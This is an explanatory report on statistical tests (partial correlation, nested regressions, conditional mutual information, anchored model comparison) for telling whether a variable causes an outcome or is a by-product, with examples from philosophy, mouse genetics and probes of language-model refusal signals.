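# Screening-off and model-comparison tests for telling causal variables from epiphenomenal ones

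## Causes, by-products and screening off

An epiphenomenal variable varies with an outcome without helping to produce it. Telling such by-products from causes is an old problem in statistics and the philosophy of science, and it now also arises in research on the internals of neural networks. Two kinds of test try to tell them apart using data. Screening-off tests check whether one variable stops being informative about the outcome once another is known. Model-comparison tests fit rival causal models to the same data and rank them by a score such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

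The usual illustration is a barometer, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes from Richard Jeffrey (1969). When the air pressure over a region drops, the mercury in the barometer falls, and a storm follows a little later. Someone watching the mercury can predict the storm rather well but couldn't prevent it by holding the mercury up, because the drop in pressure causes both the fall and the storm.

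The answer is harder to see in a language model. The model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes long lists of numbers for each one. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four prompts, each with two requests that the models refuse and two close copies that they answer. One refused request concerns something the model cannot know, such as a fictional person's details; the other is unsafe or invades someone's privacy. A simple classifier told refused requests from their answered copies 82 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model and the kind of refusal, using only the numbers at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply. So something inside the network predicts refusal. It might be the step that causes the refusal, or it might be more like the mercury,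 a trace of some feature of the prompt that leads to the refusal by another route.

The two cases have the same structure. Let A be the air pressure or the prompt, M the mercury or the internal signal, and Y the storm or the refusal. A is the anchor, a variable that neither M nor Y affects. This is approximately true for the weather and true by design for the prompt, since an experimenter chose it. M correlates with Y, and the question is whether altering M would alter Y. The tests compare rival models, which are the possible arrangements of arrows among A, M and Y.

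### Screening off in numbers

Two events are conditionally independent given a third if, among cases that are alike in the third, learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. In the barometer example, P(Y | A, M) = P(Y | A), so once a forecaster knows the pressure A, learning the mercury level M doesn't change the probability of Y. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in *The Direction of Time* (1956), described such cases by saying that A *screens off* M from Y.

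Reichenbach had an example of his own, about a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady are each ill now and then, and they tend to be ill on the same nights, because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) attaches probabilities to the story. The food is bad one night in ten. On those nights each actor has an 80 percent chance of falling ill, and on other nights 10 percent. Over 1,000 nights that comes to:

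| | Nights | Both ill | Only the lady ill | Only the man ill | Neither ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad food | 100 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Good food | 900 | 9 | 81 | 81 | 729 |
| All nights | 1,000 | 73 | 97 | 97 | 733 |

In the bottom row, the lady is ill on 170 nights, or 17 percent. She is ill on 73 of the 170 nights when the man is ill, or 43 percent, so his health is good evidence about hers. On nights with bad food, she is ill on 64 of the 80 when he is ill and 16 of the 20 when he is well, which is 80 percent in both cases. On nights with good food, she is ill on 9 of the 90 when he is ill and 81 of the 810 when he is well, which is 10 percent in both cases. The food therefore screens off his illness from hers.

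The same counts also fit a different causal story. The leading lady might do the cooking and contaminate the food on some of the nights when she is ill, and the food might then make the leading man ill. If the food goes bad on 80 of her 170 ill nights and 20 of her 830 healthy ones, every cell of the table stays the same. Her illness is now a cause of his, but the food still screens off one from the other. No amount of such data could distinguish the two stories without further information, such as that the food was bad before anyone was ill.

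### Chains, common causes and common effects

Three variables joined by two arrows can form three basic patterns. In a chain, A → M → Y, the variables at the ends correlate and the middle one screens them off. Smoking puts tar in the lungs, and tar causes cancer. If smoking caused cancer only through tar, then among people with equal tar, the risk would be the same whether or not the tar came from smoking. In a common-cause pattern, M ← A → Y, the ends also correlate and the middle screens them off, which is why the troupe's table fits both the restaurant and the cook.

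A common effect, A → Y ← M, works the opposite way. The two causes are independent, but they become correlated when one looks only at cases with a particular value of the effect. Imagine a set of 400 prompts, of which 100 are harmful and unanswerable, 100 are only harmful, 100 are only unanswerable, and 100 are neither. Harmfulness and unanswerability are independent in this set. If a model refuses every prompt with either property, it refuses 300, and two thirds of those are harmful. Among the refused prompts, all the answerable ones are harmful, since nothing else could have led to the refusal, but only half of the unanswerable ones are. Ruling out one explanation for a refusal therefore makes the other more likely. A researcher who collected only refusals would find a negative correlation between harmfulness and unanswerability that is absent from the full set.

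This makes it risky to hold variables constant simply because they are available, but it also helps in inferring the direction of causation. A chain in either direction and a common cause all imply the same independences, so these patterns don't reveal the direction of causation, which Reichenbach had hoped to get from common causes. With three variables and no hidden causes, only a common-effect structure makes two variables independent overall but dependent given the third. Many algorithms that infer causal graphs from data search for this pattern.

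### The assumptions behind the inference

According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, then one causes the other or they have an earlier common cause. The common cause must raise the probability of each event, and it must screen them off from each other both when it is present and when it is absent. Together these conditions entail the correlation, and in that sense the common cause explains it. The principle concerns kinds of event and does not establish what happened on a single occasion. For example, on a night when both actors are ill, the chance that the food was bad is 64 in 73, or about 88 percent.

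Philosophers have proposed exceptions to Reichenbach's principle. Nancy Cartwright imagines a factory whose process yields a chemical 80 percent of the time, purely by chance, and releases a pollutant exactly when it yields the chemical. Neither substance causes the other. Their common cause is the running of the process, but it doesn't screen them off: when the process runs, they appear together with probability 0.8, where independence would give 0.64. Clark Glymour replies that no such factory exists, which is a fair answer if the principle is an empirical generalization but a poor one if it is supposed to be a conceptual truth. Elliott Sober points out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries with no common cause. One can answer that successive years are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the correlation in the sample does not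 reflect a correlation in the probabilities. But actors who are ill on Monday tend to be ill on Tuesday too, so the same defence might rule out Reichenbach's own example.

Modern work on causal graphs replaces the principle with the *causal Markov condition*: once one knows a variable's direct causes, only its effects give further information about it. The condition can fail if the chosen set of variables leaves out a common cause or if the variables are measured too coarsely. For example, if a weather station logs the pressure only as "high" or "low", the exact height of the mercury still gives information about the exact pressure, and so about the storm. The logged pressure then fails to screen off the mercury from the storm, even though the mercury is only a by-product.

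The Markov condition lets us infer independences from missing arrows in a causal graph. Inferring missing arrows from independences requires *faithfulness*, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. For example, a gene may code for a protein and also suppress another gene that codes for the same protein, so that the amount of protein is independent of the first gene's activity even though the gene affects it by two routes. Cartwright and Holly Andersen argue that such violations are widespread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithfulness as a methodological rule for preferring a graph that implies an independence to one that merely permits it.

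### Defining "epiphenomenal" by intervention

The standard definition of a by-product relies on the difference between observing a variable's value and setting it. Someone who sees that the leading man is ill should put the chance that the leading lady is ill at 43 percent, but someone who makes him ill by putting an emetic in his coffee should leave it at 17 percent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(M) for setting M from outside. In the graph, this intervention deletes the arrows that point into M and changes nothing else.

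Jalaldoust and Zabeh (2025), in *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality*, use this idea to define the term. Their subject is a long dispute in neuroscience over whether the brain's collective oscillations, its waves, influence behaviour or only echo the firing of individual neurons, its spikes. With M for the candidate variable and X for the other variables whose values one takes into account, M is epiphenomenal to Y given X if

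P(Y | X, do(M)) = P(Y | X).

In words: among cases with the same X, setting M from outside leaves the distribution of Y just as it was when nobody interfered.

Under this definition, whether a variable counts as epiphenomenal depends on what is in X. If X is empty, smoking fails the condition, because making people smoke changes how many of them get cancer. If X contains tar, and tar is the only route from smoking to cancer and nothing else links the two, smoking meets the condition. It is then "epiphenomenal given tar", even though it still causes cancer. Similarly, if brain waves affect behaviour through certain spikes and the electrodes miss some of those spikes, the waves count as causal. If the recording covered all of those spikes and every common cause, the same waves would count as epiphenomenal. A claim that a variable is a mere by-product is therefore incomplete without a graph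 and a list of the variables in X.

A variable that resists screening off may still be epiphenomenal if a hidden common cause drives both it and the outcome. Recordings of waves improve predictions of behaviour even when the spikes are already available, but Jalaldoust and Zabeh show that this need not mean the waves influence behaviour. If an unrecorded factor drives both, the waves can carry information about that factor that the recorded spikes lack. For almost all causal models, no amount of passive data can determine whether the variable is causal without assumptions about the graph or an experiment.

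### Activations, probes and interventions

The numbers that a neural network computes while it processes an input are its *activations*. Because activations stand between the prompt and the output, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, propose treating research on the insides of language models as a search for mediators, the variables through which a cause produces its effect. A *probe* is a small model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, like the classifier that picked out refused prompts. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the activations. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, and that later layers of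 the network may never use the information.

One sensible check is whether the activations predict more than the prompt does. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes to tell upcoming refusals from confident errors, and compared them with predictors that used only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. The probes outperformed these predictors by 7.4 percentage points on one small model and 16.3 on another; on a third, the difference was within the noise. This comparison is better evidence than raw accuracy, but a feature of the question that it missed could still drive both the signal and the refusal. Kazei writes that whether the model uses what the probe finds is "a separate question".

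An *intervention* tests directly whether a variable is a cause or a by-product. Researchers remove, replace or add to some activations, let the network continue, and see whether the output changes. When Son and colleagues added their refusal signal to prompts that the models would otherwise have answered, refusals generally went up, so the signal does have some causal effect. The increase was large in one model family and small in another.

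It can still be unclear which variable an intervention has changed. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* describes two distinct signals, and adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. The signals had different effects when researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness signal switched the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal signal mostly left it at "No". A probe that predicts refusal might be detecting either signal.

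A single probe can also mix causes with by-products. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truthfulness probe's reading down into many small features. Some of these also ranked high for their estimated influence on the model's output, and removing them flipped between 13 and 27 percent of its true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. Probes can also miss causes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both problems in image models that count objects. A probe recovers the count accurately from some late activations, although swapping them no longer affects the prediction. It recovers very little from some earlier activations, although swapping those changes the model's answer.

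## Choosing the variables and the rival causal graphs

Fat mice and lean mice differ in which genes are active in their fat tissue. Derry, Zhong and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of Genes and Networks Driving Cardiovascular and Metabolic Phenotypes*, measured this activity and body fat in a population of 360 mice. They summarized the activity of more than a thousand genes, all tied to one region of chromosome 8, as a single number, which had a correlation of 0.61 with the percentage of body fat. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the gene activity makes mice fat or being fat changes the gene activity. Something unmeasured, such as how much each mouse eats, might also affect both.

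### Why two variables are not enough

Let M be the gene activity and Y the body fat, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and round the correlation to 0.6. Each of these three models reproduces it:

- M → Y: Y = 0.6M + noise, where the noise has variance 0.64.
- Y → M: M = 0.6Y + noise, again with variance 0.64.
- M ← H → Y, with a hidden cause H of variance 1: M = 0.775H + noise and Y = 0.775H + noise, where each noise term has variance 0.4.

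If H and the noise follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the three models imply the same joint distribution of M and Y, so measuring more mice wouldn't help tell them apart. But the models predict different results from interventions. Raising M by one unit raises Y by 0.6 on average in the first model and has no effect on Y in the other two.

The problem extends beyond these equations. Zhu, Sova and colleagues (2012) note in *Stitching together Multiple Data Dimensions Reveals Interacting Metabolomic and Transcriptomic Networks* that the two directions have equal probability distributions, because P(M) P(Y | M) always equals P(Y) P(M | Y). A hidden common cause can also produce the same distribution as either direction. For two yes-or-no variables, *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (2015) proves that every model in which one influences the other has an observationally equivalent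 model with only hidden common causes. The proof uses substitution. Suppose hidden factors λ determine M, so that M = f(λ), and Y depends on both λ and M. Replacing M with f(λ) in the equation for Y makes Y depend on λ alone, which removes the arrow from M to Y.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are *Markov equivalent*. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) gives Verma and Pearl's criterion that two graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables, whatever the direction of the arrows, and contain the same common effects. M → Y and Y → M meet this criterion because they link the same pair and neither contains a common effect.

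One option is to assume that the true model belongs to a restricted class of equations. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that a suitable restriction makes the two directions distinguishable, because the equations are generally simpler in the causal direction. But this only helps if the assumption is true, and linear equations with normal noise don't have this asymmetry. For those, *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) notes that equivalent graphs can produce the same covariances, so the likelihood (the probability that a fitted model gives to the data) can't separate them.

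### Adding an anchor

Researchers can use a third variable to determine the direction if they already know something about its place in the graph. They can use the anchor A because neither M nor Y affects it. Ideally, A is also randomized, which rules out hidden causes it shares with M or Y.

*Structural Model Analysis of Multiple Quantitative Traits* (Li, Tsaih and colleagues, 2006) lists ten possible graphs for an anchor A and two traits, M and Y. In nine of them, A affects M, Y or both, and the traits are linked by an effect of M on Y, an effect of Y on M, or an unobserved factor. In the tenth, A affects both traits and nothing else links them. In four of the ten, such as the common effect A → Y ← M, the anchor is independent of one trait, so a researcher who chooses an anchor that correlates with both traits can discard those four. The other six make up the causal, reactive and independent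 models, with one graph each, and the full model, with three.

The independence that marks each model follows from the missing arrow. In the causal model, A influences M and M influences Y, so the joint probability is

P(A, M, Y) = P(A) P(M | A) P(Y | M).

Dividing by P(A) P(M | A), the probability of A and M together, gives P(Y | A, M) = P(Y | M), so M screens off A from Y. The same step works for the reactive and independent models. The full model links every pair of variables, so it implies no independence.

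| Model | Arrows | Independence | Correlations, if all relations are linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A → M → Y | A and Y, given M | r(A,Y) = r(A,M) × r(M,Y) |
| Reactive | A → Y → M | A and M, given Y | r(A,M) = r(A,Y) × r(M,Y) |
| Independent | M ← A → Y | M and Y, given A | r(M,Y) = r(A,M) × r(A,Y) |
| Full | every pair linked | none | no constraint |

Suppose the correlation between A and M is 0.5 and the correlation between M and Y is 0.6. The causal model then predicts a correlation of 0.3 between A and Y. If the observed correlation differs from 0.3 by more than sampling error can explain, that is evidence against the model.

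The independence of A and Y given M means little on its own, since a variable unrelated to both M and Y would also be independent of Y given M. In *Disentangling molecular relationships with a causal inference test*, Millstein, Zhang and colleagues (2009) therefore also require three dependences. A and Y must be associated, A must be associated with M given Y, and M must be associated with Y given A. The second dependence counts against the reactive model, in which Y screens off A from M.

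The chains A → M → Y and A ← M ← Y and the common cause A ← M → Y imply the same independences, so researchers have to use what they know about A to choose the direction of the arrows. If they know that neither M nor Y causes A, only A → M → Y is left, because the other two graphs have an arrow into A. Zhu and colleagues apply this reasoning to crosses between strains, where the genotype plays the role of A, and find that only one graph in each such group of three is plausible.

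### Genotype as an anchor

An animal's genotype, the set of DNA variants it carries, is a good anchor for a causal graph because it is fixed at conception and later traits don't change it. *Genetic analysis of blood molecular phenotypes reveals common properties* (2023) examined 23,539 combinations of one genetic variant and two molecular traits. It considered only graphs in which causation runs from the variant to the traits, since the reverse has no biological meaning.

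Genotype is also close to random, because chance decides which of a parent's two variants goes into each egg or sperm. Millstein and colleagues compare this to randomly assigning patients to treatments in a clinical trial. In a cross between inbred strains, the offspring can grow up in the same cages on the same food, so little else correlates with the variant.

However, randomization doesn't fully separate neighbouring stretches of DNA, because offspring tend to inherit them together. If the anchor affects M and an unmeasured neighbouring variant affects Y, the anchor will correlate with Y by a route that bypasses M. *Causal Model Selection Hypothesis Tests in Systems Genetics*, by Chaibub Neto, Broman and colleagues, therefore relies on randomization only for unlinked positions in the genome.

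An anchor's effect can also depend on experimental conditions. Zhu and colleagues compared two studies of one yeast cross that differed slightly in the amount of leucine, an amino acid, in the growth medium. Variation at a gene called LEU2 was linked to the activity of 203 genes at 80 milligrams of leucine per litre, but to only 57 at 100 milligrams. Combining M from one study with Y from the other could therefore give a misleading graph, even though the genotypes were the same.

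### Anchors for neural networks

In work on a single trained model, the prompt is the natural anchor, because an experimenter can write pairs of prompts meant to differ in one respect and assign them at random. But every edit to a prompt changes the wording along with the intended attribute, and a model may react to the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer in 14.1 percent, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

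So the edit itself is a sound anchor, but "the patient's gender" may not be. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study that reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style, they found significant effects in only 5 of 120 tests. A clear gender bias did remain under the same comparison in a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

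Researchers have used prompts in this way to study whether a language model's written reasoning produces its answer. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) treats the instruction as the anchor (this report's term), the written reasoning as M and the answer as Y. It compares the causal, independent and full models with a fourth graph, "isolation", in which neither the instruction nor the reasoning influences the answer. Leaving out the reactive model makes sense here because the language model writes its reasoning before its answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) chooses among similar graphs by changing one variable at a time, for instance by replacing the reasoning with random reasoning, so it does not have to rely on independences in passive data.

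Other questions concern what makes some trained networks better than others. Each observation is then a whole network, M might be the size of its weights, and Y its accuracy on new examples. The anchor can be a hyperparameter, which is a setting that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. It comes before both M and Y, and researchers can draw it at random. However, a learning rate affects almost everything about a network, so it probably affects Y by routes that don't go through M. It also stops being an anchor if researchers adjust it after looking at the accuracy, because Y then affects A. And each observation requires a training run, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

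Random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, are easier to defend as random. Nobody has reason to prefer seed 17 to seed 18, and no property of the trained network can affect the choice. But seeds are weak anchors in most other respects. They have no natural order, so nothing learned about seed 17 carries over to seed 18, and a study needs several runs per seed to estimate an effect. If one seed controls all the randomness, those runs will be identical. With separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order, a study can hold the weights fixed and vary the order. Seeds may be more useful alongside another anchor. If the learning rate is A, for example, different seeds make M vary among networks that share a learning rate.

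### What the full model covers

Suppose the three correlations are 0.5 between A and M, 0.5 between A and Y, and 0.6 between M and Y. The causal and reactive models would each need one of the 0.5s to be 0.3, and the independent model would need the 0.6 to be 0.25. Only the full model fits, but it fits in several ways:

| What links M and Y | Effect on Y of raising M by one unit |
|---|---|
| M affects Y, and A also affects Y directly | 0.47 |
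| Y affects M, and A also affects M directly | 0 |
| A affects both, and M and Y share a hidden cause | 0 |

Chaibub Neto and colleagues include all three under the full model because their maximized likelihoods are identical. Data on A, M and Y cannot distinguish them without an intervention or a further assumption. A result in favour of the full model is therefore not evidence that M is at least partly causal, because M could be either a cause of Y or a by-product.

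Combinations of these explanations also fit. If A affects Y only through M, but M and Y also share a hidden cause, then holding M constant no longer makes A and Y independent. The course notes *Causal model selection* show how to estimate M's effect on Y in that case with instrumental variables, by dividing the covariance of A and Y by the covariance of A and M. Here that gives 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, more than twice the estimate in the table's first row. The hidden cause would have to push M and Y in opposite directions, which these correlations permit. The estimated change in Y from raising M by one unit is therefore 0, 0.47 or 1, depending on which arrows one rules out.

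Leaving the full model out of the comparison hides this uncertainty. *The trouble with triples* classified sets of a genetic locus, a gene's transcript and its protein in two mouse populations. When it compared three models, it chose the causal one for 32 percent of sets in one population and 10 percent in the other. Adding more models, including a "complex" one in which the locus can also affect the protein directly, halved those shares to 16 and 5 percent. The complex model was chosen for 46 and 35 percent. Many of those cases probably reflect errors in measuring the transcript, but that doesn't make the simple causal verdict more reliable.

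The names of the models also vary between papers. In the formulas that Zhu and colleagues use, and in those that Rosa, Valente and colleagues (2011) review in *Inferring causal phenotype networks using structural equation models*, the "independent" model lets M and Y remain correlated once A is known. It is therefore equivalent to the full model as defined here. When such a paper reports an "independent" relationship, M might still affect Y.

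### M must vary when A is fixed

If A determines M completely, we can't tell whether M is causal, even with the right graph and a randomized anchor. Suppose A is whether a prompt is harmful, and an internal signal M is on for every harmful prompt and off for every harmless one. The model refuses 90 percent of the harmful prompts and 5 percent of the harmless ones. We would see the same rates whether the signal caused the refusals or they came about by another route and the signal had no effect. To tell which is true, we would need harmful prompts with the signal off, which this example doesn't have.

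Now suppose the signal is on for only 80 percent of harmful prompts. If it causes refusal, the model might refuse 90 percent of those prompts when the signal is on and 5 percent of harmful prompts when it is off, or 73 percent overall. Under the independent model, the refusal rate would be 73 percent whether the signal was on or off.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes the general problem. If M is a function of A, then M and Y are independent given A even when M is the only direct cause of Y, because A already contains all the information in M. This violates faithfulness, so the PC algorithm, a standard method that deletes the link between any two variables it finds independent, gets the graph wrong. It deletes the link between M and Y because A screens them off, and the link between A and Y because M screens them off, which leaves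 Y with no causes in the graph.

The leftover variation must also come from something that changes M itself, which errors in measuring M don't do, and that source shouldn't affect Y by another route. In mice, chance and other genes provide plenty of variation, though some of those genes may affect both traits. Written reasoning varies even for a fixed prompt if the model samples its words at random. Suitable variation in activations is harder to find because the prompt fixes all of them. Among harmful prompts, activations vary only because the prompts differ in content or wording, and those differences might also affect refusal directly.

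### What to write down before looking at the data

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten well-known papers on the internal workings of neural networks and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed them in part. They chose the papers by hand, so the count says little about the field as a whole, but their remedy is cheap. Authors should state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For a comparison of the four models, that means writing down:

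1. What counts as one observation (a mouse, a prompt, a trained network), and how and under what conditions to measure A, M and Y.
2. Who or what sets the anchor, and why M, Y and their other causes can't influence it. If the anchor is an edit to a prompt, this includes the harmless rewording that will serve as a baseline.
3. The rival graphs, including the full model, with the independence that each implies and a reason for every arrow left out.
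4. What makes M vary when A is fixed, and whether the same thing could affect Y by another route.
5. At least one assumption to test, and what would follow if it failed.
6. The conclusion to draw from each possible result, especially if only the full model fits.

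## Testing whether one variable screens off another

The causal, reactive and independent models each imply that two of the variables are independent once the third is known. In a finite sample, chance nearly always leaves some correlation between those two even after accounting for the third, so researchers need to test whether it is larger than chance would explain. The appropriate test depends on whether the variables are continuous or categorical and whether their relationships are linear.

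The running example uses 100 mice, each measured for a genotype score (A), a gene's activity (M) and body fat (Y). Each variable is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is 0.6 between A and M, 0.5 between M and Y, and 0.30 between A and Y.

### Partial correlation

To find out whether A still helps to predict Y once M is known, one can subtract from each variable the part that M predicts. The best straight-line prediction of A from M is 0.6M, and that of Y is 0.5M. The *partial correlation* of A and Y given M is the correlation between the leftovers, A − 0.6M and Y − 0.5M. It follows from the three ordinary correlations:

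r(A,Y | M) = [r(A,Y) − r(A,M) × r(M,Y)] / √[(1 − r(A,M)²) × (1 − r(M,Y)²)]

The numerator of the partial correlation between A and Y given M is 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so M screens off A from Y. The same formula gives (0.6 − 0.30 × 0.5) / √(0.91 × 0.75) = 0.54 for A and M given Y, and (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.30) / √(0.64 × 0.91) = 0.42 for M and Y given A.

| Pair | Correlation | Held constant | Partial correlation | z with 100 mice |
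|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and Y | 0.30 | M | 0 | 0 |
| A and M | 0.60 | Y | 0.54 | 6.0 |
| M and Y | 0.50 | A | 0.42 | 4.4 |

The last column comes from Fisher's z test, which Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe as the fastest such test in common use. For n observations and k variables held constant,

z = √(n − k − 3) × ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

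If the true partial correlation is 0, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 percent of the time, so a value outside that range is called "significant" at the 5 percent level. Only the causal model fits the table, since the reactive model needs a zero in the second row and the independent model needs one in the third. A real sample would rarely give exactly 0 in the first row. If the correlation between A and Y had been 0.38, the partial correlation would be 0.12 and z would be 1.1, which chance could easily produce.

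*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) notes that when A, M and Y are jointly normal, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence. Otherwise, one can hold without the other. Suppose A is 0 or 1 equally often, M is A plus normal noise, and Y is M³. All of A's effect on Y passes through M, yet the best linear prediction of Y from M and A gives A a weight of −0.5, because a straight line in M fits the curve badly and including A reduces the error. With enough data, a test for zero partial correlation would reject the true model.

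Shah and Peters also correlate residuals, but let researchers predict A and Y from M with any method, including flexible machine-learning models. Their statistic, the generalised covariance measure, is the average product of the two residuals, divided by its standard error. The test works if both predictions are accurate enough. It can miss dependence that doesn't show up as a correlation, but testing for any kind of dependence between the residuals causes false alarms. For example, if A sets the *spread* of both M and Y and nothing else links them, M and Y are independent given A, but the residuals from predicting each of them from A tend to be large together.

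### Nested regressions

Regression extends the same check to more kinds of data. One fits Y with M alone, then with M and A, and compares the errors:

- Reduced model: Y = b₀ + b₁M + error
- Full regression: Y = b₀ + b₁M + b₂A + error

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁) / q] / [RSS₁ / (n − p)]

RSS₀ and RSS₁ are the sums of squared errors of the reduced and full regressions, q is the number of added coefficients (here 1), and p is the number of coefficients in the full regression (here 3). With 100 mice, an F above about 3.9 is significant at the 5 percent level. In the running example, M alone accounts for 25 percent of the variance in Y, and adding A leaves this at 25 percent, so F is 0. When we predict M instead, Y alone accounts for 25 percent of the variance in M, and adding A raises this to 47 percent, so F is 41.

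With a single anchor variable, F depends only on the partial correlation and the sample size, so the two tests agree. Regression is more convenient when A has several categories. A mouse can carry zero, one or two copies of a variant, and Millstein and colleagues give one copy and two copies separate coefficients, so they needn't assume that two copies have twice the effect of one. The course notes *Causal model selection* describe a simpler version, which regresses Y on M and checks whether the residuals differ between genotype groups. It is a little less sensitive because it doesn't also remove the part of A that M predicts. A partial correlation of 0.10 in the running example would appear as a correlation of 0.08.

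For an outcome such as refusal, which is either yes or no, researchers can use logistic regression and a likelihood-ratio test:

Λ = 2(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the natural logarithms of the maximized likelihoods, which scores such as AIC also use. If A adds nothing, Λ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom, and for q = 1 it exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time.

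Both tests need regressions of the right form. Adding M² and M³ to the two regressions would remove A's spurious contribution in the cubic example, but the analyst has to think of adding them. Averin and colleagues also point out that a zero coefficient generally shows only that A doesn't change the average of Y. A could still change Y's spread.

### Conditional mutual information

*Conditional mutual information* measures dependence of any shape. For variables in categories,

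I(A; Y | M) = Σ P(a,m,y) ln [ P(a,y | m) / ( P(a | m) P(y | m) ) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. The fraction compares how often a and y occur together, among cases with the same m, with how often they would if they were independent. The total is zero exactly when M screens off A from Y.

The statistic G² is 2n times the sample estimate. One compares it with a chi-squared distribution with (number of A values − 1) × (number of Y values − 1) × (number of M values) degrees of freedom. In Reichenbach's theatre troupe, the illnesses of the leading man and leading lady over 1,000 nights give a G² of 81 when one ignores the food, far above the threshold of 3.84. When one separates the nights of bad food from the nights of good food, every count equals the count expected under independence, so G² is 0.

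This test needs enough observations in each cell of the table. Holding ten yes-or-no variables constant splits the data into up to 1,024 groups, most of them nearly empty in a modest sample. Marx and Vreeken (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence on Discrete Data using Stochastic Complexity*, write that commonly used tests often fail to detect dependence, especially when they condition on several variables.

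Researchers often sort continuous variables into bins so that they can use G², but binned M is a different variable from M. If the running example's variables are jointly normal and researchers record M only as above or below average, A and Y keep a correlation of 0.14 within each half. A large study would then reject the causal model because of the binning, as with the weather station's coarse pressure log.

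Nearest-neighbour methods avoid bins. For each observation i, one finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, using A, M and Y together. Then one counts the observations within that distance when looking only at M, only at A and M, and only at Y and M. The estimate, as Averin and colleagues give it, is

Î(A; Y | M) = ψ(k) + (1/n) Σᵢ [ψ(kᵢ(M)) − ψ(kᵢ(A,M)) − ψ(kᵢ(Y,M))],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large counts. No formula gives the chance distribution of this estimate, so researchers create one by shuffling. Shuffling A freely would also break its link with M, which conditional independence allows. *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (2017) therefore swaps values of A only among observations with similar M. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme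 if M does screen off A from Y, is then the share of shuffled data sets whose estimate is at least as large as the real one, as in *Non-parametric Conditional Independence Testing for Mixed Continuous-Categorical Variables* (2023). The method assumes little about the shape of the relations, but it is slow and typically needs larger samples.

Even with a flexible test, two observations almost never share exactly the same value of a continuous M, so one can only compare observations with similar values. The small differences in M might then account for whatever link remains between A and Y. Shah and Peters prove that if a test keeps false alarms to 5 percent for every continuous distribution in which A and Y are independent given M, it has at most a 5 percent chance of detecting any particular dependence. Every useful test therefore requires assumptions that rule out some distributions, for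 example that the relations between the variables are smooth.

The theorem doesn't apply if the variable held constant takes only a few values, because one can then run an ordinary independence test within each value. Genotypes and prompt edits usually take only a few values, so it is relatively easy to test whether M and Y are independent given A. But the causal model depends on A and Y being independent given M, and M is usually continuous.

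### The four-condition rule

Geneticists combine these tests into a rule that Millstein and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Eric Schadt. M counts as a cause of Y if:

1. A is associated with M.
2. A is associated with Y.
3. A is associated with M given Y.
4. A is independent of Y given M.

The running example meets all four. In practice, researchers often establish the first two when they choose the anchor, and decide between the models with the other two. For condition 3 they test whether A improves a prediction of M from Y, and for condition 4 whether A improves a prediction of Y from M. Each test either reaches significance or doesn't, which gives four possible results:

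| | A doesn't significantly improve the prediction of Y from M | A significantly improves the prediction of Y from M |
|---|---|---|
| **A significantly improves the prediction of M from Y** | Causal | Independent |
| **A doesn't significantly improve the prediction of M from Y** | No call | Reactive |

"No call" means that the data don't favour any of the models. This can happen even when the causal model is true. Suppose M and Y have a correlation of 0.95, and A has a correlation of 0.30 with M and 0.285 with Y. M screens off A from Y exactly, but Y is so strongly correlated with M that it nearly screens off A from M too. The partial correlation of A and M given Y is only 0.10, which a study of 100 mice would usually miss.

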